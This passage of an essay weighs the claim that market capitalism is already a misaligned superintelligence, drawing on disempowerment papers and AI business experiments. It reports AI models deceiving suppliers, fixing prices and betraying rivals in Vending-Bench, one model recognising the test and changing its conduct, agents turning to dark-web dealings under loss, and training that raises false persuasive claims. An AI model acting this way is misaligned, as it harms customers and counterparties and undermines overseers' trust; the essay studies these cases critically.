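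Miles also distinguishes two kinds of speed. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long a single piece of work takes. A disk sent by post has high throughput because it can hold a lot of data, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Companies can likewise get through huge amounts of work by sharing it out, but they can't react faster than the people who make their decisions, and they're usually slower. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them.

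### The three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks they can do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they have.

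The market is closest to the collective form of superintelligence. Only some of its parts are fast. Share prices can respond to news within seconds, but planning and building a factory still takes years. It's also hard to see the market as a quality superintelligence. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. Markets can reward someone like Einstein, but they have no obvious way to combine ordinary physicists into a thinker of his ability.

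Even the collective form has a high threshold. Bostrom's definition, as given in *Collective superintelligence*, requires performance across many very general domains that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". If the market system is a cognitive system at all, it was already one when Bostrom's book came out in 2014, so to qualify it would have had to far surpass its own 2014 performance by the time Leggett wrote.

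Some people define superintelligence more loosely. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk by the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl, who said that it has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they have abilities that individuals lack. The market system easily qualifies in this sense, but so do the democracies that regulate it, so calling the market a superintelligence no longer implies that people can't match it.

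### Markets rather than companies

Most of these objections are about single companies, but Leggett's argument is about the whole system. A company that keeps a bad chief executive for years tends to lose ground to companies that don't. Markets can also get around the problem of recognising good ideas, because thousands of companies can try different ones and customers decide which survive. This is slow and wasteful, but it can reward an idea that every expert would have rejected.

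Arbital makes an exception for share prices, saying that nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the prices of S&P 500 companies over a month. Prices can be badly wrong, but people can't tell in advance whether they are too high or too low. For this narrow kind of estimate, a stock market passes the first half of Arbital's test, and Leggett could reasonably call it superhuman.

Choosing a strategy is harder for markets. Arbital notes that nobody knows how to use $100 million to set up a market that would design a nuclear reactor at least as good as any a person could suggest. Prices help people plan, but people and companies still have to make the plans. At a badly run company, for example, investors may all know that the chief executive should go, and the share price may reflect it, but the chief executive stays until someone persuades the board to act or buys enough shares to replace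 the board.

The whole system can fail the test too. In Scott Alexander's example, fish farms compete away their profits, although anyone can see that agreeing to filter their waste would be a better strategy. The owners might sign a contract to do this, but then they would be doing the planning that the market had failed to do.

It's also unclear that the system as a whole has return to capital as its goal, or has any goal. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker suggests that a market may behave like an agent with preferences about who gets what. Those preferences could depend on whether Alice or Bob gains 25,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms, even though the totals are the same. They would presumably come from the traders' own wishes, with more weight for those who have more to spend. That goal would differ from return to capital, because buyers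 want low prices and owners want high profits. Such a market could still neglect poor people and ignore pollution, but its output would change with its customers' wishes.

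## What AI adds, and why the system has not destroyed us so far

If the market system is a dangerous superintelligence, people have done surprisingly well under it. World life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800 and is over 70 now, and average income has grown more than tenfold. States and scientists deserve much of the credit for these gains, because they provided sewers, vaccines and schools, but the gains came while corporate capitalism was spreading over most of the world.

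### The objection from progress

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts applied the usual case for fearing AI to corporations. That case holds that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most goals they might have would be disastrous for people, and that the systems will therefore probably take control of the future and ruin it. Grace found that most of the argument also works for corporations, but few people think that corporations will end humanity, so Grace concluded that the argument proves too much.

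Leggett accepts the conclusion that Grace expects readers to reject, so the substitution alone doesn't refute him. He still has to explain why the disaster hasn't happened. Grace mentions three possible explanations: corporations consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat; they aren't smart enough; or they aren't coherent enough. If corporations aren't smart or coherent enough, Leggett can keep his warning only by giving up the claim that a superintelligence already exists. The first explanation is more useful to him, because corporations may not always have people inside them.

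Leggett allows that human life has value to the system where a return depends on it. That exception could largely explain why the system has not destroyed us so far, since companies have needed healthy workers and customers with money to spend.

Rising living standards may also be a poor guide to the danger. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick accepts that AI will broadly improve material well-being in the near term, but expects it to corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital further. This is possible, but it makes Leggett's claim harder to test, because he needs some evidence other than growing prosperity that would count against it.

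### Why economies have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* develops the idea that economies serve people because they depend on people's work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. The two figures overlap, because one measures what people buy and the other what they earn. In the paper's example, farmers, shippers and baristas provide a cup of coffee mostly to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because someone else pays for the customer's work.

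The paper's argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
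5. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, companies can spend their profits on changing the law.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to stay alive.

This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, because companies and governments that kept people in charge could lose out to those that didn't.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60. AI then quadruples production but cuts the workers' share to 20%. They now receive 80, a third more than before, and can buy more of whatever has become cheap to make. But the supply of land is fixed, and if its price rises in line with total income, the workers can afford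 only a third as much of it as before. A similar rise in the price of food or energy could be fatal.

*Feeding the Beast* warns that if the state taxed the profits and shared them out as a remedy, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. It compares such a state to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Norway is a counterexample because it has oil wealth but remains a democracy with generous public services. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

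The second step explains less of the past than it seems to. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, yet treated them with great cruelty. An economy's need for people protects them only if they can use that need to bargain, by leaving, striking or voting. This makes AI more worrying, because a strike achieves little when machines can do the work. The example of slavery also suggests that political rights protected people more than the economy's need for labour did by itself.

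*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Leggett for the view that corporate capitalism is already misaligned with human flourishing, but the first step of its own argument is more favourable to the present system. If Leggett is right, stopping AI would leave an existential threat in place, whereas on the paper's account it would preserve most of what keeps the economy useful to people.

### Prediction and control

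Leggett says AI makes people easier to manage. In his account, growing computing power lets the machine automate the "analysis, prediction, and manipulation of human behaviour". The machine can then adjust "both rational and irrational incentives" to pay less for labour and to steer politics towards higher returns.

Leggett gives no examples on the poster, but the first use might work as follows. Suppose three drivers would accept 8, 12 and 16 for the same delivery job. A company that has to offer them all the same fee must pay each of them 16, or 48 in total. If it can predict each driver's minimum, it pays only 36. The drivers do the same work, so the market is equally efficient, but the company keeps 12 that would have gone to them. An irrational incentive might be a badge for working ten days in a row.

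Prediction could also help workers and voters, who can use AI to compare employers or check a politician's claims. Leggett's argument holds only if companies gain more from prediction than the people they deal with do, which is plausible where companies hold most of the data.

Leggett's account also does not fit easily with the idea that AI will replace workers, since a company has no reason to manipulate people it no longer employs. Manipulation could come first, with companies using AI to get more out of workers until machines become cheaper. Even after that, governments and companies would still have a reason to influence people as voters.

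### Economies that serve nobody

If machines replaced people entirely, it would be unclear what the economy was for. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, the inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its staff with machines, an automated fund buys its shares, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Each change can be profitable, but by the end nobody benefits.

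In the smallest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other forever without a human customer.

Alexander doubted that this would happen on purpose. The first companies must sell to people, and later ones must sell to people or to companies that do, so nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. People should also remain the final owners, even if they own the companies through many layers of funds. He thought an accumulation of small errors was a more likely cause. If each of a hundred layers of companies preserved 99% of the goals of the layer below it, only 37% of the original goals would remain at the top. He did not expect such a future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an entire economy around it.

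Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gave a reason why owners might lose out too. Pueyo assumed that firms which keep more of their earnings grow faster, and wrote the earnings that all firms keep as:

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is the value of production, w the wage, L the amount of labour, K the amount of capital, i the payments to households that own capital, δ depreciation and g net taxes. Pueyo then imagined extremely advanced technology and governments that hardly restrain markets. In this scenario, selection favours firms that lower every term after F. Wages fall to subsistence, or to nothing if machines are cheaper than people, and payments to owners fall too. Eventually firms buy only from each other to grow.

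A firm that pays dividends has less to reinvest, so it grows more slowly than an equally profitable rival that keeps all its profits. Firms that have no owners, or that belong to other firms, could therefore outgrow the rest. This conflicts with Leggett's description of the system's goal as maximising return to capital. If the system came to maximise growth at the owners' expense, return to capital would have been only a temporary goal.

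Real owners have ways to stop this. The Dodge brothers sued to make Ford pay a dividend, and most shareholders would object to a company that planned never to pay them. Pueyo's result depends on removing such obstacles, and Pueyo presents it as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Pueyo also draws some hope from it, because if the rich are in danger too, they have a reason to support an economy that no longer aims at growth.

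### Firms run by AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how a fully automated company might work in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Companies now struggle to hire and train talented people. An automated company could copy its best engineer, or an entire successful team, as many times as its computers allowed. Copies of its chief executive could review every product, answer every customer and pool what they learned.

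This would remove several of the limits that make today's companies unlike a superintelligence. It would also strengthen selection between companies. A successful human company can't reproduce itself, because its skills and culture belong to particular people. If it could, profitable habits, including those that harm others, would spread much as genes do.

Patel thinks that automated staff would work for the company's profit without human employees' private aims. If so, they might also lack the conscience or fear of prison that leads people to refuse an order. But shareholders would find it harder to supervise a chief executive who knew vastly more than they did. The company might then stop serving its owners, as in Pueyo's thought experiment.

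Even these companies would need the market. Their internal plans can drift from reality, and Patel expects profits and losses to keep correcting them. He gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

### Training models to win customers and votes

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves when it competes for approval or money. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and another AI, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the simulated audience's comments.

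They tested the models on new material and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
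| False election claims | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| False social media claims | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Only Llama on social media made fewer false claims after training, and it still became slightly more popular.

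The changes look larger as percentages of the starting rate. Qwen's false social media claims rose by 189%, but more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but in the paper's tables the first figure is Llama's and the second is Qwen's.

El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to real people, which gives some support to Leggett's claim about manipulation, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

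The simulated customers chose between pitches without receiving the product. Real customers can return a watch case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that competition for approval can reward dishonesty when the audience can't check the facts. Voters and social media users often can't check them, so the result probably applies better to politics than to selling watch cases.

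### Models that run a business

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods and sets prices for a year, and its score is the money left at the end. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results for three models in September. Each ran the business alone six times, and they competed against each other in four games:

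| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented past prices and misrepresented agreed terms |

These three models did not fix prices together, but earlier ones did. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July game in which each model bought water at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol reported it to the management and demanded a penalty, but the management never intervened. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus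 with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200.

The pursuit of profit produced both the price agreement, which would have hurt customers, and Sol's betrayal of it, which helped them, though only by a cent. Rules against price-fixing exist so that companies will compete on price, but nobody enforced such rules in this game.

It is less clear that dishonesty increases profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, which fits the idea that good behaviour is a competitive disadvantage. But Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of honesty on profit.

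Some models also recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the research paper about the test. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake, placed only small orders, and came twelfth. A model that thinks the people it deals with are fake may be more careful than usual, as here, or more willing to cheat.

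Real businesses have proved harder. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial that Andon Labs began on November 30. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a seller of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so AI may still be able to run one, but the trial shows that a good score in a simulation is weak evidence of success outside it.

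Losses may also bring dangers. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. It found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent uses, and that the available ways to recover them were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web.

In all these business tests, the researchers told the models to make money. The results show that some models will deceive others when given that goal, which matters if companies put such models in charge of a business. But the tests don't examine Leggett's claim that the market itself imposes the goal and rewards those who pursue it most ruthlessly. Testing that would require a market in which honest and dishonest agents compete for investment over many rounds, with customers, courts and regulators who can respond.

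### AI companies as a test case

AI companies offer a more realistic test, because some of their leaders say their own product could be catastrophic. In *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026), Nick Couldry argued that they keep building it anyway because of the economic system they work in.

Couldry's main evidence is a September 6 blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki warned that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning. He also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over improving AI. He wanted companies to "pace" this process but did not call for a halt, because he thought it was "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for pacing. Two employees, David Robinson of OpenAI and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, resigned because they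 thought their companies were not taking the danger seriously.

Pachocki's reason for continuing is that a company that stops will fall behind and its rivals will build the technology anyway. This closely matches Leggett's third mechanism. The resignations fit too, since people who put another goal first left and the companies carried on.

But about three weeks after Pachocki's post, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. This is hard to explain if competition always overrides fear. It may still have been good business, because a dangerous product can lead to lawsuits and new regulation. The pause in the series was also fairly short, since Andon Labs was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. The episode suggests that a leading company can withstand a delay of weeks or months, though it doesn't show that one could stop for years while its rivals went on.

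A longer pause would probably need an agreement, like the one that would keep every fish farmer's filter running. People at two rival companies have called for pacing, which suggests that some of the companies' leaders would welcome such an agreement. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Governments could permit a narrow agreement on safety or set a limit that applies to everyone.

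Couldry calls capitalism the underlying disease, but includes competition between national economies among its causes. That competition might keep the AI race going even without private investors. A government laboratory that feared a foreign rival would have much the same reason to hurry, even if nobody expected a financial return.
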